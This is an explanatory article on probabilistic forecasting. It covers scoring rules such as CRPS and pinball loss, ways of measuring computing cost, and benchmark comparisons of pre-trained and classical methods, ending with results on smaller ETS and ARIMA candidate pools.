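# Computing cost and accuracy in probabilistic forecasting, and when cheaper methods are good enough

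## Probabilistic forecasts, how they are scored, and what they cost to compute

A probabilistic forecast states how likely the possible outcomes are, whereas a point forecast gives one best guess. Weather services, retailers, grid operators and health authorities use probabilistic forecasts because many decisions depend on the range of what might happen. For instance, a shop that stocks exactly its median demand forecast can expect to run out on about half of all days. Forecasting methods range from formulas that take milliseconds on a laptop to neural networks and physical simulations that take hours on large machines. The computing required differs by factors of thousands, but the differences in accuracy are often small. Judging whether the extra computing is worthwhile requires a way to score forecasts and an understanding of which steps use the most computing.

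### One forecast in four forms

Suppose a shop forecasts tomorrow's sales of a product as a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20. This distribution is the fullest form of the forecast, and the shop can calculate any probability from it, such as the 16% chance that demand exceeds 120 units.

The shop could also keep only a few quantiles. Demand should fall below the 10% quantile, here 74 units, with probability 10%. The 50% quantile (the median) is 100 units and the 90% quantile is 126. The 10% and 90% quantiles form an 80% prediction interval. Alternatively, the method could return a sample of equally likely scenarios, such as 74, 90, 100, 110 and 126 units. Weather forecasters produce such a sample, called an ensemble, by simulating the atmosphere several times from slightly different starting points.

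These forms carry different amounts of information. *Beyond Point Forecasts*, a survey of the field by Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026), points out that a handful of quantiles does not specify what happens in the tails or how outcomes depend on one another. The shop cannot tell from three quantiles for Monday and three for Tuesday whether a busy Monday tends to precede a busy Tuesday. Scenarios that cover both days can show this, but a method that must draw hundreds of them usually needs more computing than one that outputs quantiles directly.

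### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the shop's forecasts are calibrated, demand over many days should fall inside their 80% intervals about 80% of the time. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distributions are, and it depends on the forecasts alone. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery argued in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (2007) that forecasters should seek the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated.

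One of their simulations shows why calibration is not enough. On each of 10,000 occasions, they drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew an outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows μ and forecasts the second distribution. The "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always forecasts the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has mean 0 and variance 2. Both passed the standard graphical check of calibration, but the ideal forecaster's distributions are narrower and shift with μ, so they are far more useful for making decisions.

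### The scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into one number that reflects both calibration and sharpness. All the formulas below measure error, so lower is better. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), the standard reference, uses the opposite convention, in which higher is better. Most recent papers use lower-is-better scores, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes.

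For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

$$\text{Brier} = (p - o)^2$$

(Some authors add up the squared differences for "yes" and for "no", which doubles the number.)

Pinball loss scores a single quantile. With *q* for the forecast quantile at level τ and *y* for the outcome:

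$$L_\tau(q,y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

At the 90% level, the score penalizes each unit of demand above the forecast nine times as much as each unit below it. The forecaster therefore minimizes the expected penalty by choosing a value that demand exceeds one time in ten.

The interval score, or Winkler score, applies to an interval from *l* to *u* that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α. It is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside:

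$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole distribution. With *F(x)* for the forecast probability that the outcome is at most *x*, and *X* and *X′* for two independent draws from the forecast:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2 dx = E|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X-X'|$$

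The indicator **1**{*y* ≤ *x*} is 1 when *y* ≤ *x* and 0 otherwise. The right-hand version is easier to use. It is the average distance from the scenarios to the outcome, minus half the average distance between scenarios.

Suppose the shop's customers ask for 130 units. The forecast then scores as follows.

| Score | Stated forecast | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 16% chance of more than 120 | (0.16 − 1)² | 0.71 |
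| Pinball, 10% | 74 | 0.1 × 56 | 5.6 |
| Pinball, 50% | 100 | 0.5 × 30 | 15.0 |
| Pinball, 90% | 126 | 0.9 × 4 | 3.6 |
| Interval, 80% | 74 to 126 | 52 + 10 × 4 | 92 |
| CRPS | 74, 90, 100, 110, 126 | 30 − ½ × 19.84 | 20.1 |

An exact formula gives a CRPS of 19.9 for the full normal distribution, so the five scenarios approximate it closely here. A point forecast of 100 would have scored 30, because the CRPS of a single value is its absolute error. The shop's probabilistic forecast therefore reduced the score by about a third.

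The scores are closely related, so studies that report different ones are often measuring much the same thing on different scales. The interval score of 92 is ten times the sum of the two outer pinball losses. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, and it also equals twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels. The five scenarios, read as quantiles at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, have an average pinball loss of 10.04, and doubling that gives the same CRPS of 20.1. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) prints this identity without the factor of two, which the paper's own definition of the quantile score requires.

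All four rules are proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. Gneiting and Raftery showed why this matters using 16,015 two-day forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each from an ensemble of five simulations. They turned each ensemble into a normal distribution and multiplied its spread by a factor *r*. The raw ensembles were too narrow, with typical errors 1.55 times as large as their spread implied. The CRPS was best at *r* = 1.62, close to that ratio. The linear score, which is the forecast's probability density at the observed value, is improper. It was best at *r* = 0.05, so a forecaster trying to optimize this score would claim near-certainty.

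Coverage and average width, which many studies report for intervals, can also mislead. Gneiting and Raftery compared several types of 95% interval on 100,000 forecasts of a simulated process whose variability changes over time. One type covered 95% of outcomes with an average width of 3.79. The interval from the true distribution had the same coverage but an average width of 4.00, so it looks slightly worse. But its interval score was better (9.55 against 10.64), because the narrower type shrank to a single point just when the process was most variable.

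### Baselines and skill scores

A single outcome says little about a method, so studies average scores over many forecasts. Even an average means little by itself. A CRPS of 20 units would be poor for a product that sells 30 a day and excellent for one that sells 3,000. Researchers therefore compare the score *S* with that of a simple baseline on the same cases. When a perfect forecast scores zero, as it does under all four rules except the interval score for a fixed-width interval, the skill score is:

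$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{S}{S_{\text{baseline}}}$$

A skill score of zero means the forecast is no better than the baseline, and a negative score means it is worse. In weather forecasting, the usual baseline is climatology, the historical distribution for that place and time of year. For sales, the baseline might be demand on the same weekday last week, with a spread taken from past errors.

The choice of baseline can make the difference between two methods look larger or smaller. For example, suppose a method that needs a lot of computation has a CRPS of 8.0 and one that needs little has a CRPS of 8.2. Against a baseline that scores 10, their skills are 20% and 18%. Against a weak baseline that scores 20, their skills are 60% and 59%, and both methods look very good, so skill scores are more informative when the baseline is competitive.

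### Where the computing goes

*Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues, 2022) divides the computation in regular forecasting into three parts: searching for a suitable model and its settings, training the model, and inference, which means producing forecasts from the trained model. The share of computation each part takes depends mainly on whether the method is local or global.

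A local method fits a separate model to each series. The classic example is exponential smoothing, which gives recent observations more weight than old ones. The widely used program *ets* fits several variants of it to a series, selects the best by a statistical criterion and uses that one to forecast. It repeats all these steps whenever the user wants a new forecast. Search, training and inference therefore run together as one process, which takes little compute per series but is repeated for every series.

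A global method trains one model on many series together. Training takes a lot of computation up front, but the user can spread it over all later forecasts. On weekly retail data, Januschowski and colleagues measured about 30 milliseconds per series for the full *ets* cycle. A recurrent neural network needed about an hour of training and then 100 milliseconds per series. For 1,000 series processed one after another, *ets* would take 30 seconds and the network roughly 3,700, more than 120 times as long. For a million series, if training still took an hour, the network would take about 3.5 times as long. In this comparison, the network remains slower however many series share the training, because its inference alone takes longer per series than the full *ets* cycle.

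The split between training and inference also changes over a model's life. During development, most of the time goes into training, because researchers train one candidate after another. In one production system that Januschowski and colleagues describe, inference took more than 80% of the computing, so retraining half as often would cut the computing bill by at most a tenth.

Developers have already trained pre-trained time-series models on large collections of series, so almost all of the user's computing happens at inference. Besher and colleagues timed several methods on hourly traffic data from 963 road sensors, using one graphics processor. A recurrent network with quantile outputs took 170 seconds to train and 0.3 seconds to forecast. Chronos-2, a pre-trained model from Amazon, took 5 seconds to load and 661 seconds to forecast, excluding its original training. TimeGrad, a diffusion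 model that builds each scenario by removing noise over many steps, took 285 seconds to train and 16 seconds to forecast. These are single runs with particular software, so only the general pattern is reliable. Physics-based weather forecasting also needs a lot of computing at the forecasting stage, because each ensemble member is a new simulation. Computing can be measured in seconds, arithmetic operations, energy or money, and choosing among these measures is a separate problem.

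### Why extra computing buys less and less

Even a perfect method cannot know tomorrow's demand exactly. Suppose outcomes really follow a distribution *G*, given everything the forecaster could know, and the forecaster states *F*. Gneiting and Raftery show that the expected CRPS then splits into two parts:

$$E\,[\text{CRPS}] = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}E|Y-Y'|}_{\text{unavoidable}} + \underbrace{\int \big(F(x)-G(x)\big)^2 dx}_{\text{avoidable}}$$

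*Y* and *Y′* are independent draws from *G*, so the first part depends on the world and the available information, not on the forecasting method. Computing can reduce only the second part, the avoidable loss. Because this part is a squared distance, halving a forecast's distance from the truth removes three quarters of it, so most of the gain comes early.

In the earlier example, the climatological forecaster, who does not know μ, has an expected CRPS of 0.798, and the ideal forecaster, who does, has one of 0.564. No method can improve on climatology by more than the difference of 0.234, so the highest possible skill score is 29%, although the scale nominally runs to 100%. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each doubling of computing halves the variance in μ that the forecaster cannot account for. The CRPS then falls from 0.798 to 0.691 after one doubling, 0.631 after two and 0.598 after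 three, so the first doubling lowers it by 0.107 and the third by only 0.032.

Retail demand forecasts also have a minimum expected error. If customers arrive independently at a known average rate, daily sales follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. *Scaling-aware rating of Poisson-limited demand forecasts* (2022) describes this as a limit on sharpness that forecasters often cannot beat. For the shop's product, with a mean of 100, it implies a standard deviation of 10 and an expected CRPS of about 5.64. The shop's forecast has a standard deviation of 20, twice what it should be, and would average about 6.56. This large and obvious flaw therefore raises the expected CRPS by 0.92 units, and the shop could fix it by halving the spread, which takes almost no computing.

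Arnold and colleagues break an average CRPS down into miscalibration, minus discrimination (the ability to tell situations apart), plus uncertainty. They estimate miscalibration by recalibrating the forecasts against past outcomes and measuring how much the score improves. Where miscalibration accounts for most of a method's excess error, recalibration may improve the score more than a bigger model would. Their "uncertainty" is the score of a constant baseline forecast, 0.798 in the example above, and not the floor of 0.564. Good forecasts can and should score below this baseline. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) uses the term in the same way, and its uncertainty term for a set of solar-flare forecasts is a Brier score of 0.211.

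Only additional information can change the floor. For example, *G* is different for a shop that knows about tomorrow's promotion than for one that doesn't. More computing helps only to the extent that it extracts something from the data that a method using less computing misses.

### The M competitions

Forecasters have argued over simple and complex methods for decades. Much of the evidence comes from the M competitions, named after the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, in which organisers compare many methods' forecasts of the same series. *Wielding Occam's razor* (Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021) recounts the history. In the 1970s many econometricians regarded ARIMA models, which predict a series from its own past values and past errors, as the best available. ARIMA models fitted past data very well, but in the first and third competitions, published in 1982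 and 2000, they forecast no better than simple exponential smoothing. As late as 2018, Makridakis and colleagues found that machine-learning methods were less accurate than statistical ones when each model learned from one series alone. Machine learning moved ahead by small margins in the M4 and M5 competitions (published in 2020 and 2022), after entrants trained models across many series at once. These results predate the wide use of pre-trained time-series models and mostly concern point forecasts.

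## How to measure computing effort fairly

The measured computing effort of a forecast depends on the unit a study uses and the steps it counts. Either choice can reverse the ranking of two methods.

### Seven measures of cost

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | The amount of arithmetic, on any machine | Time spent moving data or waiting |
| Parameter count | The size of the model | How much work the model does with each parameter |
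| Wall-clock time | How long the user waits | How many processors were busy, and their price |
| Processor-hours | Total processor time | Differences between processors |
| Peak memory | Whether the method fits on a machine | How long it runs |
| Energy | Electricity used | The price of the hardware |
| Money | Machines and staff in one unit | Little, but prices vary by place and date |

A FLOP count doesn't depend on the hardware, which makes it attractive for comparing studies, but it can be a poor guide to running time. In *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning*, Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock (2022) timed an image-recognition network on a graphics processor (GPU) before and after splitting the matrix in each layer into two thinner ones. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about 2*n*³ operations. Replacing one of them with the product of an *n* × *r* and an *r* × *n* matrix changes this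 to about 4*n*²*r*, which is less whenever *r* is below *n*/2. The split cut the FLOP count considerably, but the network ran more slowly because the GPU had to start more operations and move more data. Removing the layers that rescale data between steps barely changed the FLOP count but made the network much faster.

In the same tests, running time rose in line with FLOPs only for matrices with about 4,096 rows or more. Many forecasting models are small, so their FLOP counts may be a poor predictor of their speed.

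Parameter counts can mislead in a similar way. *TiRex-2* (Podest, Pichler and colleagues, 2026) plotted the accuracy of nine pre-trained time-series models against their parameter counts. No model in the plot was both smaller and more accurate than TabPFN-TS, which treats forecasting as a regression on calendar features. But on the same test collection, described in *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), TabPFN-TS took 109 seconds per 100 series, while TiRex took 0.2 seconds and was slightly more accurate.

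Such gaps arise partly from how a model reads a series. TiRex groups 32 time steps into one input. *TempoPFN* (2025) describes a model that reads up to 3,072 steps one at a time, so it processes 32 times as many inputs, whatever its parameter count. The parameter count can also be ambiguous. TiRex-2, the successor to TiRex, uses 38.4 million parameters for a single series and 82.5 million for several related ones. Podest and colleagues plotted it at 53.8 million, an average over the tasks in the test.

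Wall-clock time matters directly to users, and on a rented machine it is proportional to the bill. But it varies so much with hardware and software that Bartoldson and colleagues call comparisons across papers "dubious at best". For example, Podest and colleagues measured 18 milliseconds for Chronos-2 to forecast one series of up to about 2,000 steps. *FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) reports 230 milliseconds for the same model, about 13 times as long. Its tests ran on a different GPU, shared by up to twelve jobs, and some of its series were longer.

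Januschowski and colleagues suggest measuring both the longest time any single series takes and the total time for all of them. With enough machines working in parallel, the slowest series determines the wait, while the total determines the processor-hours. A million series at 30 milliseconds each take 8.3 hours on one processor and five minutes on 100, but both use 8.3 processor-hours. Training one global model is harder to divide among processors. If 16 processors shorten a training run from ten hours to one, the processor-hours rise from 10 to 16.

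Peak memory matters mainly as a limit, because a method can't run if it needs more memory than the machine has. In the tests by Obermeier and colleagues, the pre-trained model Toto-2.0 needed 10.6 gigabytes of GPU memory and TiRex-2 needed about 0.9. A method's highest memory use matters more than its typical use. A version of XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, used 4.7 gigabytes of main memory in the median run and 68.8 in the largest.

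Energy is average power multiplied by time, so a chip that draws 300 watts for 10 seconds uses 3,000 joules, or 0.83 watt-hours. Most processors report their power draw, but operators can set the same chip to run faster at higher power or slower at lower power, so energy figures also depend on the settings. Money is the only one of these measures that can include staff time. It also makes different machines comparable. If a machine with a GPU costs three times as much per hour as one without, a method has to run more than three times as fast on the GPU machine to save money.

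### Which steps to count

The average cost of a forecast combines search, training and inference:

$$c = \frac{S + R\,T}{N} + I$$

*S* is the cost of searching for a model and its settings, *T* the cost of one training run, *R* the number of training runs, *N* the number of forecasts and *I* the inference cost of each. A local method that refits for every forecast has a constant cost per forecast, *L*. The global model becomes cheaper once the number of forecasts exceeds

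$$N^* = \frac{S + R\,T}{L - I}$$

provided that *L* is larger than *I*. In the earlier retail example it was smaller, so the neural network could never catch up.

A slower local method changes the result. Suppose the local method takes 1.5 seconds per series, and the network still needs an hour of training and 0.1 seconds per forecast. With one training run and no search, the network uses less total computing time after about 2,570 forecasts. The table shows the network's computing time over a year of weekly forecasts, with and without a search of 50 trial training runs. The local method takes 1.5 seconds per forecast throughout.

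| Series | Network trained | Seconds per forecast, no search | Seconds per forecast, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Once | 0.17 | 3.63 |
| 1,000 | Monthly | 0.93 | 4.39 |
| 1,000 | Weekly | 3.70 | 7.16 |
| 10,000 | Once | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | Monthly | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | Weekly | 0.46 | 0.81 |

For 10,000 series, the network takes less computing in every row. For 1,000 series, which method takes less depends on the retraining schedule and on whether the study counts the search. A paper that reports only the final training run would greatly understate the computing the team used to develop the network.

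Measured times can produce the same kind of reversal. Obermeier and colleagues timed two versions of XGBoost on one server. The ordinary version took 8.1 minutes to train and 1.13 seconds per forecast. A version that predicts all future steps at once took 19.5 minutes to train and 0.53 seconds per forecast, so its total time is lower after about 1,140 forecasts. A grid operator who updates a forecast every 15 minutes would reach that number in 12 days, but one who forecasts once a day would need more than three years and would probably retrain long before then. Where the paper reports computing times, it does not specify whether training includes the search for settings, which would change the break-even point.

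Human work also belongs in *S*. Januschowski and colleagues point out that a method needing expert supervision may cost more than an automatic one that needs far more computing. If an analyst costs $60 an hour and a machine $1, an eight-hour day of manual tuning costs as much as 480 machine-hours.

### Whether someone else's pre-training counts

The argument for leaving out pre-training is that the developer has already paid for it, and one more user doesn't increase the cost. A retailer choosing between a downloaded model and a local method should therefore compare only the costs of set-up, inference and any further training, which depend on its choice.

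The argument for counting the computing used in pre-training is that it takes electricity and hardware. A developer deciding whether to build a pre-trained model has to include it, as does a researcher asking which approach gets the most accuracy from a given amount of computing. Leaving it out also favours methods that do more of their work in pre-training.

Dividing training time among all users' forecasts is reasonable in principle, but the total number of forecasts is rarely known. Podest and colleagues trained TiRex-2 on two GPUs. If training took two weeks, a duration assumed here for illustration, it used about 2.4 million GPU-seconds. That would add a negligible 0.0024 GPU-seconds to each of a billion forecasts, but 2.4 GPU-seconds to each of a million, which is several times what inference uses.

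The final training run is also only part of the computing used to develop a model. To test the six steps they used to generate training data, Podest and colleagues removed each step in turn and trained three models each time, so this one set of experiments took 18 full-length runs.

For a user's decision, the total should exclude pre-training. Researchers who claim that a method is efficient in general should report pre-training on a separate line, so that readers can add it if they need it. If a user pays a provider for each forecast, the price may already include part of the pre-training, and adding it would count that part twice.

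### Where comparisons go wrong

Many studies run neural networks on a GPU and statistical methods on an ordinary processor (CPU). This can fairly reflect how people use each method, but the resulting times depend on the hardware as well as the method. In a smaller test by Obermeier and colleagues, Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 typically ran 6 to 9 times slower on eight CPU cores than on a GPU. On the datasets with the most additional inputs, TiRex-2 ran up to about 70 times slower, so no single conversion factor can correct for the difference in hardware.

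Batch size, the number of series a model processes at once, matters because a GPU can often handle many series in little more time than it takes to handle one. A large batch suits a retailer that forecasts its whole catalogue overnight, but doesn't help a control room that needs one forecast immediately.

Speed can also vary greatly between implementations of the same model. TiRex-2 can either reread a series after each new block of data or keep a running summary and update it. For a series of about a million steps, Podest and colleagues measured 2.07 seconds for rereading and 0.016 seconds for updating, a 133-fold difference with the same trained model. The measured time also depends on what counts as one forecast. *TempoPFN* reports a median time of 20.67 seconds for its model, which includes making several passes over altered copies of the data and averaging the results. A single pass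 takes about 8 seconds. Either time is fair to report if the accuracy reported with it comes from the same procedure.

Loading a model can take longer than forecasting with it. In the FETS tests, Toto-2.0 took 15.8 seconds to load and 0.47 seconds to forecast. The model has to be reloaded for every forecast unless it stays in memory between them. The first few forecasts after loading are also often slow, because the software is still preparing the GPU. Podest and colleagues therefore ran 32 forecasts before they started the clock, then averaged the times of 200 more. They also made the program wait for the GPU to finish each forecast, because otherwise the clock can stop too early.

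Unequal tuning distorts accuracy rather than time, and it is harder to notice. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each method's CRPS on validation data varies across randomly chosen settings with a mean of 8.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 10 settings will average 8.09 and the best of 100 will average 7.90. The method tuned with 100 settings will appear better by 0.19 on average, only because more settings were tried.

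In *Show Your Work* (2019), Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues proposed that researchers report the expected best validation score for each number of settings tried. Readers can then compare two methods at the same number of settings. But testing one setting of a large network can take as long as testing thousands for a small model, so giving both methods the same time limit is usually fairer.

Pre-trained models complicate this further. Users typically run them with default settings, which appears to involve no tuning, but the developers chose those defaults through their own experiments. If those experiments used the same public benchmarks, the models have already been partly tuned for the test.

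### How fev-bench times its methods

Shchur and colleagues built fev-bench, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, from 96 public datasets in areas such as energy, retail and health. Forty-six of the tasks include covariates, which are additional inputs such as prices or weather. Most tasks require forecasts from several successive dates, called windows, so that a result doesn't depend on a single period.

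Shchur and colleagues score probabilistic forecasts by pinball loss at nine quantile levels, scaled by how much each series usually changes from one season to the next. The baseline is Seasonal Naive, which repeats the value from one season earlier. To combine the tasks into one skill score, they divide a method's error on each task by the baseline's and take the geometric mean of these ratios, so that halving the error on one task and doubling it on another cancel out.

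For each task, they add up the time for training and inference across all *W* windows and *N* series, then rescale it:

$$\text{time per 100 series} = \text{total time} \times \frac{100}{N \times W}$$

The published figure is the median over the 100 tasks. Measuring time per 100 series puts tasks of very different sizes on one scale, but it makes global models look slow on small tasks. Suppose a network takes 60 seconds to train for each window, and inference takes almost no time. With 1,000 series, the formula gives 6 seconds per 100 series. With one series, it gives 6,000 seconds, as if the user had trained 100 separate networks. Thirty-four of the 100 tasks have only one series, although many of those series have several variables. fev-bench also retrained the neural networks without pre-training for every window, which many users would not do.

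The models also ran on different hardware, with one GPU for pre-trained models and 16 virtual CPU cores for statistical and other trained models. Batch sizes ranged from 16 to 512 among the pre-trained models, partly because some needed smaller batches to fit in memory.

Two of the benchmark's rules affect measured accuracy. If a statistical method took more than six hours on a task, Shchur and colleagues gave it the baseline's score, so running slowly lowered its measured accuracy. This happened on four tasks for AutoARIMA, which selects an ARIMA model automatically. If a developer reported that a pre-trained model had been trained on data from a task, Shchur and colleagues replaced its score with that of another model, Chronos-Bolt. They did this on 28 tasks for Moirai-2.0, so more than a quarter of its scores are Chronos-Bolt's.

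### How FETS separates the costs

On the 54 energy datasets in the FETS benchmark, pre-trained models with weather and calendar inputs were the most accurate overall. Obermeier and colleagues report each method's loading time, inference time per forecast, training time and peak memory separately, so a reader can put them into the cost formula for any number of forecasts. A single combined time, like the one in fev-bench, doesn't allow this.

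| Method | Loading (s) | One forecast (s) | Training (min) | Peak GPU memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, no covariates | 0.19 | 0.23 | none | 1.0 |
| TiRex-2, no covariates | 3.06 | 0.68 | none | 0.9 |
| Toto-2.0, no covariates | 15.80 | 0.47 | none | 10.6 |
| Chronos-2, further trained on each dataset | 0.23 | 0.46 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| XGBoost | not measured | 1.13 | 8.1 | none |
| Random forest | not measured | 1.13 | 37.9 | 0.5 |

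All figures are medians. The pre-trained models that had no further training shared GPUs, so they would probably have run faster alone. The decision-tree methods, XGBoost and random forest, had 250 tuning trials for each quantile, while the pre-trained models used their default settings.

Obermeier and colleagues timed one forecast at a time and found Chronos-2 about three times as fast as TiRex-2, but they warn that batching can change which model is faster. On fev-bench, where models process series in batches, Podest and colleagues found TiRex-2 about three times as fast, at 0.27 seconds compared with 0.84 for Chronos-2. The two benchmarks also used different GPUs and data, so batching may not explain the whole reversal. The most relevant figure for users is the one measured under conditions closest to their own.

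### How to read a Pareto frontier

A Pareto frontier shows which methods are worth considering once cost and accuracy are both known. To find it, sort the methods from cheapest to most expensive and keep each one that is more accurate than everything cheaper. For any method left out, there is an alternative that costs no more and is at least as accurate. These are some of the results from Shchur and colleagues:

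| Method | Seconds per 100 series | Skill (%) | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 0.2 | 42.6 | Yes |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.3 | 38.9 | No |
| Seasonal Naive | 0.5 | 0.0 | No |
| Chronos-2 | 0.8 | 47.3 | Yes |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.9 | 42.2 | No |
| AutoARIMA | 20.1 | 21.3 | No |
| TabPFN-TS | 109.4 | 41.5 | No |

Only TiRex and Chronos-2 are on the frontier, even when all 21 methods in the benchmark are included. Chronos-2 takes four times as long as TiRex, and its error is about 8% lower. Whether that improvement is worth the extra time depends on how much harm errors do in the user's application, which the frontier doesn't show.

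Seasonal Naive's position depends heavily on how computing effort is measured. It only copies old values, yet it appears slower than a neural network. Its half-second is probably almost all overhead, such as starting the program and preparing the data, and it ran on a CPU while TiRex ran on a GPU. Measured in FLOPs, Seasonal Naive would require the least computation and be on the frontier. Similarly, TabPFN-TS is on the frontier that Podest and colleagues drew with parameter counts, but far from this one, which uses running time.

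Small gaps on a frontier may also be noise. Chronos-2's skill score on fev-bench is 1.8 points higher than TiRex-2's, but TiRex-2 was more accurate on about half of the tasks. Shchur and colleagues estimate this uncertainty by recalculating the results on many randomly drawn sets of tasks, and they found no clear winner between TiRex and TimesFM-2.5.

Frontiers also go out of date quickly. By September 2026, fev-bench compared 29 methods. The new version of TabPFN in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) was 1.1 points more accurate than the previous one and 2.4 times as fast, but it ranked sixth, behind two variants of Chronos-2 and newer versions of TimesFM, TiRex and Toto.

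### What a fair comparison should report

- The hardware for each method, including the number of processors and whether other jobs shared them.
- Search, training, loading and inference times separately, with the number of training runs and forecasts.
- The time for a single forecast and the time per forecast in a large batch, with the batch size.
- Peak memory in the largest run, as well as the typical one.
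- The tuning budget for each method in trials and in hours, including manual work.
- Any pre-training, on its own line.
- Failures and time limits, and the scores that replaced missing results.
- Accuracy from the same runs as the times, with the uncertainty of the differences.
- A very simple baseline timed in the same way, which shows how much of each time is overhead.

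## Classical statistical methods on monthly series: fewer candidate models and cheaper intervals

Exponential smoothing and ARIMA remain common choices for forecasting monthly sales and economic series. Both are local methods, so the software repeats the whole computation for every series at every update. Forecasters can reduce this work by considering fewer candidate models and searching less often. They can also improve the forecast distribution with almost no extra computation by building it from the model's past errors.

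### How software chooses a model

Simple exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the level of a series. Each month, it moves the estimate ℓ part of the way towards the new observation *y*:

$$\ell_t = \alpha\, y_t + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}$$

If the level is 100, α is 0.2 and a shop sells 150 units, the new level is 110. This is also the forecast for every future month.

Other versions add a trend and a seasonal pattern and update them in the same way. The trend can be absent, additive (a fixed amount per month) or multiplicative (a fixed percentage). Either kind of trend can also be damped, so that it flattens out over time. Seasonality can be absent, additive or multiplicative, and the random errors can be additive or multiplicative. These choices give 30 models, known as the ETS family after error, trend and seasonality. Eleven of them sometimes cause numerical problems, which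 leaves 19 candidates.

ARIMA models usually work with the changes in a series from one month or year to the next, and use recent values and errors as terms. Seasonal versions also use values and errors from the same month in earlier years. The number of terms is called the order of the model. There are 15 combinations of terms if the order is at most 2, 70 if it is at most 4 and 495 if it is at most 8.

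Software usually chooses among the fitted candidates by an information criterion, which rewards a close fit to past data and penalizes extra parameters. The usual default for ETS models is the corrected Akaike information criterion, where lower is better:

$$\text{AICc} = -2\log L + 2k + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}$$

*L* is the likelihood of the past data under the fitted model, *k* the number of parameters and *n* the number of observations. With 60 months of data, going from three parameters to six raises the penalty from 6.4 to 13.6. The larger model therefore scores better only if it makes the data at least 36 times as likely. The criterion needs one fit per candidate, whereas testing on held-back data needs at least two.

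### Smaller pools on 50,045 series

Petropoulos and colleagues tested how many candidate models are worth fitting. They forecast the last 18 months of 50,045 monthly series from the M, M3 and M4 competitions. For each pool of candidates, the software fitted every model, chose the one with the lowest AICc and calculated its 95% interval. They measured the average time these steps took per series, running each series on one core of a desktop computer with a six-core Intel i7-8700 processor and 16 gigabytes of memory.

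The experiment used two scores, and lower is better for both. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is a method's average error divided by the average error, over the earlier part of the series, of using the value from the same month a year before as the forecast. The mean scaled interval score (MSIS) is the 95% interval score divided by the same quantity, so that series of different scales count equally.

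| Pool | Candidates | MASE | MSIS | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS, all | 19 | 1.046 | 2,374.9 | 1.268 |
| ETS, error type matches seasonality | 16 | 1.047 | 2,374.9 | 1.023 |
| ETS, no multiplicative trend | 15 | 0.947 | 8.258 | 0.797 |
| ETS, any trend is damped | 12 | 0.979 | 14.922 | 0.898 |
| ETS, all three restrictions | 8 | 0.942 | 8.201 | 0.365 |
| ARIMA, order up to 1 | 5 | 0.962 | 8.969 | 0.027 |
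| ARIMA, order up to 2 | 15 | 0.938 | 8.727 | 0.144 |
| ARIMA, order up to 3 | 35 | 0.933 | 8.745 | 0.850 |
| ARIMA, order up to 4 | 70 | 0.931 | 8.762 | 4.281 |
| ARIMA, order up to 5 | 126 | 0.932 | 8.800 | 16.065 |
| ARIMA, order up to 8 | 495 | 0.941 | 9.111 | 255.347 |

The eight-model ETS pool has two models for each basic pattern: level only, trend only, seasonality only, and both trend and seasonality. It took 71% less time than the full pool and had a 10% lower MASE. Petropoulos and Spiliotis give roughly these figures in a later summary for practitioners in *Foresight* (2025).

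However, the comparison with all 19 models exaggerates the gain for most users. The R package in the experiment has left out multiplicative trends by default since 2015, so the 15-model pool is closer to what people run. Compared with that pool, the eight-model pool took 54% less time and its MASE was only 0.5% lower, so the main benefit is speed. In significance tests at each forecast horizon, the eight-model pool was never significantly worse than any other ETS pool on either score.

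Petropoulos and colleagues also checked whether they had made a lucky choice of models. They calculated the MASE of all 337,365 pools that contain at least one model for each basic pattern, and their eight-model pool ranked in the top 1%. Since this check used the same series, it can't show how the pool would rank on other data.

For ARIMA, the best maximum order depends on the score. Searching up to order 2 gave the best intervals and took 0.144 seconds per series. Searching up to order 4 gave the best point forecasts, but it took 4.281 seconds, 30 times as long, to lower the MASE by 0.7%, and the intervals were slightly worse. Searching up to order 8 took 255 seconds and gave worse results than either on both scores. Using all six cores, the order-2 search would get through the 50,045 series in 20 minutes, and the order-8 search would need almost 25 days.

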